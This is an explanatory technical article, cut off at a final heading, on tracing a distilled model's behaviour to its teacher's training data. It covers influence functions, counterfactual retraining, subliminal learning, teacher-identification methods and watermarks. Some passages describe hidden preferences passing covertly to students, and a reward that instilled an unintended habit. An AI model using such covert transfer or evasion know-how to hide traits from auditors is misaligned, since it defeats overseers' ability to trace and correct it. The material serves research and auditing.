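# Tracing a distilled model's behavior back to its teacher's training data

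## Teachers, students and what it means to trace a behavior

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make a small, cheap model more like a large one, to merge several specialized models into one, or to copy abilities from a model they can reach only through a paid service. The student can also pick up behaviors that nobody intended, and the cause may lie in data that only the teacher trained on. Tracing a behavior means finding that data or showing that the cause lies elsewhere.

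Suppose a firm takes a small open model and trains it further on 50,000 worked algebra solutions, all written by a larger model from another developer, Company B. The new assistant is better at algebra, but when a user asks who built it, it answers "Company B". The firm searches the 50,000 solutions and finds no mention of Company B and no question about who built anything. Developers do guard against a simpler version of this problem, in which the training examples themselves misidentify the model. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists "mistaken self-identification data" among the examples that Google DeepMind's Gemma Team removes before the final stages of training, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) records that the team kept this filter for the next generation. The team does not explain where such examples come from. The filter would have found nothing to remove from the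 firm's algebra solutions.

### Training, and three forms of distillation

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). These probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model's probabilities fit its training examples. Pretraining does this on trillions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set, and many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a test or that a judge rates highly. The base model is the model a teacher or student starts from before the training under study.

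We use "teacher training data" for everything the teacher trained on, in pretraining or later, and "generated data" for what the teacher then produces for the student. In the invented example, the algebra solutions are generated data, while the teacher training data presumably includes many dialogues in which an assistant introduces itself as Company B's product.

The oldest form of distillation passes on probabilities. At each position in a text the student receives the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens, called a soft label. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss at one position as

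$$\ell(c) = -\sum_{a} q(a \mid c)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid c)$$

where *c* is the text so far, *q* is the teacher's probability for token *a*, and *π* is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two distributions agree. Ordinary training uses a hard label instead: all the weight falls on the one token that actually comes next, with no record of how likely the alternatives were.

Soft labels take up a lot of space when the vocabulary is large, and Gemma 3's has 262,000 entries. For each token, the Gemma Team therefore sampled 256 of the teacher's logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities), set the probability of every other entry to zero and rescaled the sampled probabilities. The team used this method throughout pretraining, on a corpus of web text and images. We can't learn anything about the teacher by searching such a corpus, because the teacher supplied only the training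 targets.

Another form uses only text. The teacher answers a set of prompts, and the student is fine-tuned on the answers. This works without the teacher's logits, which many commercial services do not expose, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out. The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 samples. Other groups soon built their own sets of mathematics and coding problems with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), these sets typically contain validated reasoning, so the student trains on a selection of what the teacher wrote.

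Both methods have a weakness. A student that has practiced only on other people's text gets no guidance about what to do after its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text while the teacher scores it token by token. In the cheapest version the score for a token is

$$r_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid c_t)}{p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

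The score is positive when the teacher gives the student's chosen token a higher probability than the student did, and training then makes that token more likely, while a lower probability from the teacher makes it less likely. *Motif 3* (2026) uses this method and collects one number per token from the teacher. DeepSeek found that such single-token estimates were noisy and often made training unstable, so *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the teacher's and student's full distributions.

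All three forms are in current use, often within one model family. For the smaller Qwen3 models, the Qwen Team first fine-tuned each student on text from larger teachers, then had it generate its own answers and trained its logits toward those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers six such students, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. In 2026, on-policy distillation also became a common way to merge specialist models. DeepSeek trained more than ten experts with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then distilled them into one DeepSeek-V4 model. This distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous recipe. Motif 3 has seven specialist teachers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness,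 safety and conversation. Soft labels are probably still used in pretraining too, since the Gemma Team describes Gemma 4's pretraining as similar to Gemma 3's, which used them.

This shift makes tracing harder in two ways. With several teachers, the one that scored a given answer depends on the subject of the prompt, so an investigator first needs the routing records. On-policy distillation also leaves no teacher-written text to search, and the teachers' scores may not be saved either. DeepSeek judged it impractical to store its teachers' full logits, so its system keeps a compact internal state and rebuilds the logits from it during training. To find out afterwards what the teachers contributed, an investigator would need the student's answers and the original teachers to score them again.

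### Influence as a counterfactual

To say that a training example caused a behavior is to claim that the model would have behaved differently if trained without it. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) studies how a model's predictions would change if a given training point had been missing. That change is the example's influence, and the same definition applies to a group of examples or to a change in weight short of removal. Counterfactual retraining measures influence directly by training again without the example and comparing the two models. Retraining for every candidate is impractical with a large training set, so Koh and Liang used influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, to estimate the change from the finished model without retraining.

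To use the method, we must express the behavior as a number, *f*(θ), where θ are the model's parameters. In the invented case, *f* could be the log-probability that the assistant answers "Company B" when a user asks who built it. Any quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters works. For example, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applies the method to how models generalize rules of grammar.

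Now suppose that one training example, *z*, counted very slightly more during training, by an extra weight ε. The finished parameters θ* sit at a minimum of the average loss, where there is no slope in any direction. The extra weight adds a small pull toward fitting *z* better, and the minimum moves until the curvature of the average loss balances the pull. To a first approximation the parameters move by −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ*). Multiplying that movement by the rate at which *f* changes with the parameters, and dividing by ε, gives the influence function:

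$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- ∇*L*(*z*, θ*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*, the direction in parameter space that makes the model fit *z* worse most quickly. The minus sign at the front reverses it.
- *H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It records how sharply the loss over the whole training set rises as the parameters move in each direction. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, shrinks movement in steep directions and enlarges it in flat ones. Koh and Liang describe this as the resistance of the other training points: where they hardly care, a single example can move the model a long way.
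- ∇*f*(θ*)ᵀ is the gradient of the behavior, laid on its side so that the product comes out as a single number. It converts a movement of the parameters into a change in *f*.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter. The loss on *z* has gradient −2, so raising the parameter fits *z* better. The curvature is 4, and *f* rises by 3 for each unit of the parameter. The influence is then −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. With 1,000 training examples, each has a weight of 1/1,000, so removing *z* means ε = −1/1,000, and the formula predicts that *f* will fall by 0.0015. Adding a second copy of *z* would raise *f* by the same amount.

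A positive score therefore predicts that more weight on *z* strengthens the behavior, and a negative score predicts the reverse. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) stresses that this prediction applies to changing the original example's weight, not to editing its text. If *f* is a loss, a positive score marks an example that makes the model worse.

The derivation assumes that training reached a unique best setting of the parameters. Large networks have many equally good settings, and developers usually stop before reaching any of them. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore replace *H* with a related, better-behaved matrix, the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian. They also approximate this matrix, since a table with a row and a column for every parameter is far too large to invert. The result estimates a narrower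 effect than the original derivation does, namely how the finished model would shift if someone nudged it toward *z* while penalizing changes to its other outputs and to its parameters. Grosse and colleagues expect this estimate to miss large reorganizations inside a model during training, which an actual rerun would capture. Checks against reruns are still at an early stage at the scale of language-model pretraining. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) present their check as the first systematic test of whether the top-ranked examples have properties relevant to the model's output.

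A distilled model presents a more basic obstacle, because the formula describes one training run and *z* has to be part of that run's data. An investigator could still apply the formula to a dialogue from Company B's training set, using the student's gradients, but the result would estimate the effect of training the student directly on that dialogue, which never happened. Any effect the dialogue had on the student passed through the teacher, and estimating it takes a formula that covers both models.

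### The chain from teacher data to student, and the ways around it

The path under investigation has these links:

> teacher training data → teacher, answering prompts → generated data → filter → student

Each link in the chain can change what is passed on. The teacher's training data shapes its parameters. The prompts affect which of the teacher's dispositions appear in its output; algebra questions, for example, are unlikely to lead a model to introduce itself. Where the teacher writes text, random sampling determines which of many possible answers ends up in the generated data. Filtering then determines how much of that data the student is trained on. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, dated 2027) gives the example of a coding agent that tries a sweeping repair, breaks something else, undoes the change and finishes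 with a small local fix. A developer who keeps only the final fix trains a different student from one who keeps the whole record, even with the same teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text that the teacher scores, so a change in the student also alters the feedback it receives next.

The influence of teacher training data through this chain is the change in the student's behavior that would result from removing that data and carrying the effects through every later link. The same data can also reach the student by other routes, and ignoring them will overstate the teacher's influence.

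One such route is a shared base model. In *Open-MOPD* (2026), the student seems to share a base model with its three expert teachers, which were trained with reinforcement learning for mathematics, code and instruction following. The base model's pretraining data has already affected the student before distillation begins, so if a teacher's habit comes from pretraining, the student may already have had it. A shared starting point also matters for subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible relation to that trait.

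A teacher and student that start from different models can also have trained on the same text. The Qwen Team pretrained all Qwen3 models, large and small, on one collection of about 36 trillion tokens, so a Qwen3 teacher and its student share most of their training data. To build that collection, the team used earlier Qwen2.5 models to extract and clean text from documents and to write textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and code, amounting to trillions of tokens. To that extent, every Qwen3 model is a student of Qwen2.5, whether or not it later went through a stage called distillation.

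Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) account for the overlap explicitly in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. They fine-tune a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million passages of web text, then distill it into a student with 1.4 billion parameters on the same passages. They also train a baseline model of the student's size on the passages without the teacher. If the baseline behaves like the student, the passages alone can explain the behavior. One can run a similar check in the invented case by asking the open model, before any algebra training, who built it. Text in which assistants name their makers is common on the web, so the model may already have been inclined to say "Company B".

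The prompts and the filter can also carry the data. If a developer takes prompts from the teacher's training set, the student trains on part of that set word for word. Filters are often models with their own training data, as are some of the judges in reinforcement learning. For example, the Qwen Team used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to score answers during one stage of Qwen3's training. If the firm in the invented case had used a second model from Company B to pick the best algebra solutions, Company B's data would have shaped both how the solutions were written and which ones were chosen.

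## Deciding which data is removed and what is rerun

To test whether a set of dialogues caused the firm's assistant to answer "Company B", an investigator has to compare it with an assistant made without their influence. This means deciding which models to retrain without the dialogues, whether to have the teacher write new algebra solutions, and whether to run the filter again on those solutions. Each version of the comparison measures a different effect, and the results can differ a great deal.

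For a single model, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, write the effect of removing a set *R* from the training data *D* as

$$\tau_f(R)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[f(\theta_{D,\xi})-f(\theta_{D\setminus R,\xi})\right]$$

where *f* is the behavior and ξ is the random seed, which settles such things as the order of the examples. They freeze the corpus and use the same seeds and the same number of training steps on both sides, so that only the missing examples differ. With a teacher and a student, the formula leaves open which steps to repeat.

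### The same data in two places

Suppose the dialogues were public, and both Company B and the developer of the open model trained on them. Suppose also that someone could train every combination and record how often the assistant answers "Company B". The numbers here are invented.

| | Teacher trained with the dialogues | Teacher trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Student's base trained with them | 40% | 8% |
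| Student's base trained without them | 10% | 5% |

In the top row the teacher's copy of the dialogues adds 32 points. In the bottom row it adds 5. Perhaps a base model that already knows the dialogues responds to faint cues in the algebra solutions that another model would ignore. The standard measure of such a dependence, which VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Attributing Effects to Interactions*, give for two exposures in epidemiology, is

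$$p_{11}-p_{10}-p_{01}+p_{00}=40-10-8+5=27$$

with the first subscript for the teacher and the second for the student's base. These 27 points appear only when both models have trained on the dialogues, so neither copy can claim them alone.

This makes any single share of the credit arbitrary. The dialogues raise the rate by 35 points, from 5% to 40%. Removing the teacher's copy takes away 32 of those points (91%) and removing the base's copy takes away 30 (86%), so the shares sum to 177%. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, show the same thing with smoking and asbestos. A case of disease that needs both exposures counts as preventable by removing either one. Starting from the bottom right cell instead makes each copy look minor, since the teacher's copy alone adds only 5 points and the base's copy alone adds only 3. Splitting the 27 points that need both copies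 evenly would credit the teacher's copy with 18.5, but no single removal in the table changes the rate by that amount.

An average over many students has a clearer meaning, but it reflects the mix of students as much as the data. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) makes the same point about disease, where the strength of a cause depends on how common its partner causes are. The teacher's copy of the dialogues would add 18.5 points on average if half of all students had a base model trained on them, and 7.7 points if one in ten did.

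The interaction also depends on the scale. If the top left cell were 16%, the teacher's copy would double the rate in both rows, so the interaction would be zero in log-probabilities but 3 in percentage points.

If the training data contains two redundant copies and either is enough to produce the behavior at a rate of 40%, removing them one at a time would change nothing, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that neither contributed. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) reports similar cases. Its method removed sources of training data only one at a time, and it could not attribute some generated samples to any single source.

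Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a two-by-two experiment without distillation. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on both models' instruction data, with three seeds per combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The two pretrained models differ in much more than a set of documents, so the result is evidence about the effect of pretraining as a whole.

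When teacher and student share a base model, removing the dialogues from only one side's pretraining data gives them different bases, and this mismatch can weaken transfer whatever the dialogues contain. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) fine-tuned small models to prefer an animal, had them write number sequences, and trained students on the numbers. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of the students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two starting models had the same initial weights but had seen their pretraining data in a different order, the figures fell to 47% and 6.0 points. A two-by-two test on a shared base therefore needs a control in which one side loses an equal amount of unrelated text.

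### Keeping or regenerating the data in between

The four cells also show what depends on the fate of the generated data:

| Dialogues removed from | Generated data | Rate | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher only | Regenerated | 40% → 8% | What did the dialogues add by way of the teacher? |
| Student's base only | Kept | 40% → 10% | What did they add by way of the student's own pretraining? |
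| Both | Regenerated | 40% → 5% | What would the student do if neither model had trained on them? |
| Teacher only | Kept | 40% → 40% | None, because the student trains on the same text as before |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make when the teacher's answers are stored in a fixed file. Retraining the teacher has no effect on a student that never trains on the retrained teacher's answers.

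Medical researchers face the same choice when an exposure works partly through an intermediate step. The *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* separates direct effects, effects through the intermediate step, and interactions between the two. With the generated data as the intermediate step, the 35 points divide into 3 direct, 5 through the generated data alone, and 27 that need both. The guide's "percentage mediated" includes interaction that runs through the intermediate step, so it would be 91% here, and its percentage for interaction would be 77%. Both percentages include the 27 points, so they can't be added as shares of one total.

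Soft labels allow an intermediate option, in which an investigator keeps the text and has the retrained teacher compute new probabilities for it, isolating their contribution. On-policy distillation does not allow this without changing the method, because the student's text depends on the probabilities it has already received from the teacher.

Regenerating the data also requires deciding what replaces the missing training. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher fine-tuned to count letters answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, and a student with the same base model trained on the answers. For the control, the base model answered the same prompts, and a second student trained on those answers with the same settings and seed. The first student's letter counting improved by 16.8 points, while the second student's stayed at the base model's level. The difference between the students measures the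 effect of all the teacher's extra training. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues narrowed the comparison to the subject of the training by fine-tuning a placebo teacher on synthetic documents like the real teacher's, but with no mention of animals.

The investigator must also choose whether to rerun the filter. Suppose removing a set of worked proofs makes the teacher worse at algebra. Fewer of its solutions then pass the filter, and the student trains on less data. If the investigator reruns the filter, this loss counts as part of the proofs' effect. If the investigator instead keeps the originally selected prompts and uses the new teacher's answers to them, right or wrong, the number of examples stays the same and only the content of the solutions changes. The amount of data can matter by itself. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*,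 found that hidden preferences passed more strongly to students when the training set had more distinct examples.

Sometimes the teacher influences the student only through the filter that selects the training data. In logit-linear selection, a method that Feng and colleagues also tested, the teacher writes nothing and only compares pairs of answers in an existing dataset. It does this with and without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that gives it some preference. The student then trains on the pairs for which the prompt most increases how strongly the teacher favors the answer already marked as better. Keeping the original selection in a rerun would therefore hide the teacher's influence completely.

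### One student or the average over seeds

A rate of 40% could mean that every student gives the answer four times in ten, or that four students in ten give it every time. The average is the same, but an investigator examining one student would see different results. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore define influence as a change in the whole distribution of outcomes over training runs. In a small regression task, they found that removing one training point shifted the average prediction only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs.

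Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, distinguish the average over training runs from what they call single-model attribution. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that a given dataset always produces the same model, and ask how that model would have differed if the data had been different. The firm would want single-model attribution to explain the assistant it has already released. The average over new runs is more useful for deciding whether to use Company B's solutions again.

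The single-model version is fragile in distillation because the text is sampled. Even with a fixed seed, one changed token early in a solution can alter everything after it. Ilyas and Engstrom's method requires effects to vary smoothly with small changes in the data's weight, but a sampled token either stays the same or switches to another. Averaging over several regenerated datasets keeps the answer from depending on one such switch.

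### How much the student can hold about the teacher's data

A theorem called the data processing inequality limits what can pass through the generated data. Let *R* stand for an unknown fact about the teacher's training data, such as whether it included the dialogues. Let *G* be the generated data after filtering and *S* the finished student. The mutual information *I*(*R*; *G*) measures, in bits, how much *G* reduces uncertainty about *R*. If *S* depends on *R* only through *G*, then

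$$I(R;S)\le I(R;G)$$

Training the student on *G* cannot add information about where *G* came from, as long as everything else that goes into the student, including its starting weights, seed and other data, is independent of *R* and *G* together. In that case, if the dialogues don't change the distribution of *G*, they don't change the distribution of trained students either.

The inequality does not limit the strength of a behavior. A single bit can record whether the dialogues were present, and a student could turn that bit into a change of 32 points. The inequality also does not guarantee that the information is easy to find in the generated data. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to infer whether particular examples had been in a teacher's training set. Their attack worked better on the finished students than on the teacher's answers alone,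 even though the students had learned about those examples only from the answers. The paper suggests that training, by interpolating between the answers, makes the information easier to extract. Failing to find the information in the generated data is therefore weak evidence that it is absent.

A shared base model breaks the condition, most obviously when the base was trained on the dialogues. But the condition can fail even if the base wasn't trained on them, because the base also shapes how the teacher writes and can act like the key to a cipher. Suppose *R* is 0 or 1, the shared base contains a random key *K* that is also 0 or 1, and the teacher writes 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. Someone who sees only the teacher's output learns nothing about *R*, but a student that starts with *K* can combine it with that output to work out *R* exactly.

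For a shared base *B*, the correct limit is

$$I(R;S)\le I(R;B)+I(R;G\mid B)$$

The first term is what the base already holds about *R*, and the second is what the generated data adds for someone who has the base. An auditor who reads the text without the base model may see almost none of the second term. *Beyond Owls* reports a result that fits this account. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5% after training on the letter-counting teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control. Other experiments have found some transfer between different bases, so a shared base strongly helps transfer but isn't strictly required.

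### Chains that end at a prompt or a reward

A teacher's behavior may come from its system prompt rather than from a training document. In Feng and colleagues' main experiments, the teacher prefers cats only because a system prompt tells it to love them. In one configuration, a student trained on number sequences written by this teacher named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time. The right counterfactual is to regenerate the numbers without the prompt. An influence search through the teacher's training data would still return a ranked list, perhaps of texts about cats or examples of following instructions, but removing the top entries would not test what made this teacher differ from an ordinary one.

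A behavior can also come from a reinforcement learning reward, leaving no document for an investigator to find. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to favor answers with those words over answers to the same problem without them. The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI describes a loop in which model-written answers containing the habit become fine-tuning data, and it found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5. Those examples are part of the causal chain, but the reward came first. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. An investigator would have to make these changes separately to learn how much each contributed.

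### What each level of access allows

The counterfactuals above are open only to someone who can run them, and most investigators have less access than OpenAI did.

- With all the data, weights and training code, an investigator can ask about particular documents, rewards or filters and rerun any link, although the cost of retraining limits how often. Good records matter as much as permission. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, audited synthetic speech data from their own pipeline and could not trace items exactly to their sources. The records named generators by labels that can point to different versions over time, and one checking prompt had no version number. They recommend storing the generator version, prompt, temperature, code and filter status for each item. Without such a link, several histories fit the same record, and no influence score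 can choose between them.
- With the weights of the base, teacher and student but no training data, an investigator can generate new data from the teacher and from its base, train a student on each, and ask whether the teacher's extra training matters. It is also possible to look inside the models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, compared directions in the activations of teachers and students and found a component specific to each trait. Neither approach identifies the teacher documents responsible.
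- With query access only, an investigator can measure how often each model shows the behavior, vary the prompts, and train a new student on the teacher's answers if its terms allow. This can show that a teacher is able to pass on a behavior. It cannot separate the teacher's training data from its hidden system prompt, or show that the student at hand acquired the behavior this way.

An outsider may not know which model was the teacher. The teacher's generated text can help identify it, if someone has kept the text and nobody has rewritten it. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) identified with 98.7% accuracy which model had generated financial-risk passages, but accuracy fell to 29.0% after the passages' style was rewritten.

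## Finding out which model was the teacher

Tracing a student's behavior to its teacher's training data requires knowing which model was the teacher. Computing an influence function requires that model's parameters, and rerunning its training requires its data. If the wrong model were chosen, an influence function would still rank that model's training documents, with no warning that the student had never trained on its output.

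The firm in the invented case knows which model wrote its algebra solutions, but it may not know how the open model was made. If that model's developer had already fine-tuned it on another company's answers, the firm has a second teacher to find. Outsiders usually know even less. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, note that a released model does not come with a record of whose responses it was trained on. They add that Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, which gives developers a reason not to disclose the source.

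A model's answer when asked who made it is weak evidence of which model was its teacher, because web text or a system prompt can produce the same answer as training on Company B's responses. A model distilled from Company B's model may also give another name, if its developer filtered out responses that name Company B or trained it to give a different name.

### Grammar as a signature

In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues tried to identify a teacher from its student's ordinary output. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on text from each of five teachers: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B. The tasks were summarizing, answering questions and following instructions. Because the true teacher was always one of the five, random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

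Comparing the student's wording with each candidate's did not identify the teacher. On one set of science questions, a student of Llama 3 8B had a word-overlap score of 0.54 with its teacher and 0.56 with Llama 3 70B. Classifiers that used only similarity scores had an average AUC of about 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. This is unsurprising because two answers to the same question share many words regardless of which model wrote them.

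Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, also failed to identify the teacher. Gemma 2 assigned much higher perplexity to summaries from its own student, although a teacher might be expected to assign its own student's text the lowest perplexity. Perplexity also depends on how predictable a text is for any model, which can hide the teacher's effect.

Wadhwa and colleagues had more success with grammar. They replaced each word with a tag for its part of speech, so that "Let me start" becomes verb, pronoun, verb. They took the 50 most common sequences of four tags across the teachers, recorded which ones appeared in each text, and trained a simple classifier to predict the teacher. In the paper's results table, the classifier's accuracy on student text ranged from 51% to 71% across seven datasets (the running text gives somewhat different figures for three of them).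 A classifier using sequences of up to four words scored between 44% and 68%. The grammar classifier was 2 to 13 points more accurate on six datasets and 1 point less accurate on the seventh.

This result is well above chance but too unreliable to support an accusation. The classifier also always picks one of the five candidates, even when none of them was the teacher.

### Normalizing against other candidates

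Jang and colleagues build on the same signal with a method called SCOUT, which needs only text from the suspect model and the candidates:

1. Send the same prompts to the suspect and to every candidate (200 prompts in the main tests), and keep the first 2,000 characters of each response.
2. Replace words with parts of speech and count every sequence of three to five tags. Average each candidate's counts over all prompts to make its profile.
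3. Discard the 15% of patterns whose frequency varies least between candidates, relative to the pattern's average frequency. A pattern that all candidates use equally often cannot tell them apart.
4. For each prompt, measure the distance between the suspect's counts and each candidate's profile, as one minus the cosine of the angle between them.
5. Normalize that distance by how far the other candidates are from the same profile.
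6. Pick the candidate with the lowest normalized score, or abstain if its lead over the runner-up is below a threshold set on students whose teachers are known.

The normalized score for suspect *S* and candidate *T* over *N* prompts is

$$Z(S,T)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\delta_i(S,T)-\mu_i(T)}{\sigma(T)}$$

where δ is the suspect's distance from *T*'s profile on prompt *i*, μ is the other candidates' average distance from it on that prompt, and σ is the spread of their distances over all prompts. Suppose the suspect's distance is 0.40 from candidate A and 0.45 from candidate B. If the other candidates average 0.42 from A and 0.60 from B, with a spread of 0.05 in both cases, the scores are −0.4 and −3. Everyone writes somewhat like A, but the suspect is unusually close to B, so the method picks B.

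Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models that other groups had made by further training two students of DeepSeek-R1, mostly with reinforcement learning or self-play. Ten of the twelve had received no new DeepSeek-R1 responses in that later training. Choosing among ten candidate teachers, SCOUT picked DeepSeek-R1 for all twelve models on two sets of mathematics prompts and two sets of conversation prompts, so the grammatical signature can survive substantial further training. Without normalization, the same profiles identified DeepSeek-R1 for only two of the twelve models on one conversation set and one on the other.

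To measure SCOUT's errors, the team trained 19 students on mathematics and 19 on conversation, then ran SCOUT on each student twice, once with its teacher among four candidates and once with the teacher removed. SCOUT identified the teacher of 18 mathematics students and 15 conversation students. With the teacher removed, it abstained for all 38.

Zero errors among 19 students is still compatible with a true false-match rate of up to about 15%, at 95% confidence, and the students are not fully independent because they share a few base models and teachers. The result also depends on how many patterns step 3 discards. When the team discarded 25% instead of 15%, SCOUT wrongly named a teacher for 13 of the 19 mathematics students. The team tested abstention only on students with no training after distillation, and SCOUT had to name a teacher for each of the twelve models with later training.

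### Comparing the student with an earlier checkpoint

An investigator with access to token probabilities and an earlier version of the student can use more direct evidence. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, give each candidate's responses to both versions and calculate

$$s_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell_R(y_i^{(k)})-\ell_S(y_i^{(k)})\right]$$

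where *y* is candidate *k*'s response to prompt *i*, and ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token under the reference model *R* or the student *S*. A high score means that the student's later training made this candidate's text more probable. Subtracting the reference removes the general predictability that spoils a raw comparison. (Comparing probabilities sentence by sentence can also help locate individual reasoning habits.)

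The team tested 19 students, each with four candidate teachers. The reference-based score identified the correct teacher for all 19, while raw probabilities failed for all twelve students taught by Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B. In one set of runs, the correct teacher ranked first after only 32 training examples. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public DeepSeek-R1 students that the team tested.

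When the team used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its reasoning, accuracy on those public students fell to zero, so the method is seriously limited when a teacher's reasoning is hidden. The reference model also has to predate the distillation. On the mathematics prompts, Jang and colleagues identified all twelve descendants of DeepSeek-R1's students when they used the original base model as the reference, but only three when they used the already distilled parent.

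It is harder to tell whether the top candidate was a teacher at all. Rawat and colleagues require it to have a minimum lead over the runner-up, but the typical lead varies by teacher. When they set the minimum lead without using the tested teacher's students and then removed that teacher from the candidates, the method falsely matched 5 of 19 students to another model.

### Testing for one generator's data

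Sometimes an investigator suspects one generator and wants to know whether a model trained on its output. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for image classifiers. The generator's owner uses it to make a new training set and a validation set, then trains a "shadow" classifier on the training set. If the suspect classifier trained on the same generator's images, its accuracy on the validation set should be close to the shadow's. The paper reports over 99% accuracy in telling such classifiers from others.

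The test presumes that the suspect used the generator's images. Its null hypothesis is that the suspect's accuracy is not unusually low compared with the shadow's, and the test clears the suspect only if it rejects that hypothesis. A small or noisy validation set makes rejection harder and leads to more accusations. An innocent classifier that happens to handle the generator's images well would also be accused. Applying the approach to text would require training shadow students and calibrating the test on students known not to have used the generator.

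A teacher's owner can get stronger evidence by watermarking the teacher's output in advance. A common method uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select a "green" part of the vocabulary, often half of it, and slightly raises the probability of green tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that training on watermarked text leaves a detectable trace in the student, whereas training on unwatermarked text is hard to detect in realistic conditions.

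Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a simple test for this trace. Sample the student's next token after *n* different contexts and let *g* be the fraction that are green. If the student's output is independent of the key, *g* should be near the green share γ, and a cautious p-value for a higher fraction is

$$p=\exp\left(-2n(g-\gamma)^2\right)$$

With γ = 0.5, finding 55% green tokens in 1,000 contexts gives p = e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. Xu and colleagues also strengthened the mark by using a stand-in student to choose the green tokens most likely to affect training. At the same teacher accuracy on school mathematics problems, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01.

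Some watermarks leave the teacher's average token probabilities unchanged, which makes them harder to notice. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (*Watermark Basins*, 2026) detect such marks from a student's text alone. They compute how the text would change the parameters of a small probe model and remove directions common to unmarked models. They then compare what remains with the changes produced by teacher text under the real key and under many decoy keys. If the real key matches better than each of 999 decoys, the p-value is 0.001.

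The team tested this on 1,200 students trained on one watermarked teacher's mathematical reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the method detected 79% of them when the watermark used a one-token window, compared with 29% for the best earlier detector. With a three-token window, the rates fell to 45% and 1.3%, respectively. The watermark's trace remained detectable after reinforcement learning and two kinds of model compression, but further training on unmarked text weakened it. An owner who gives each model version its own key could also learn which version was the teacher. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic has watermarked the text of Claude models released since August 2026, so this evidence may become more common, but only for those who hold the keys.

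### When several histories fit the same output

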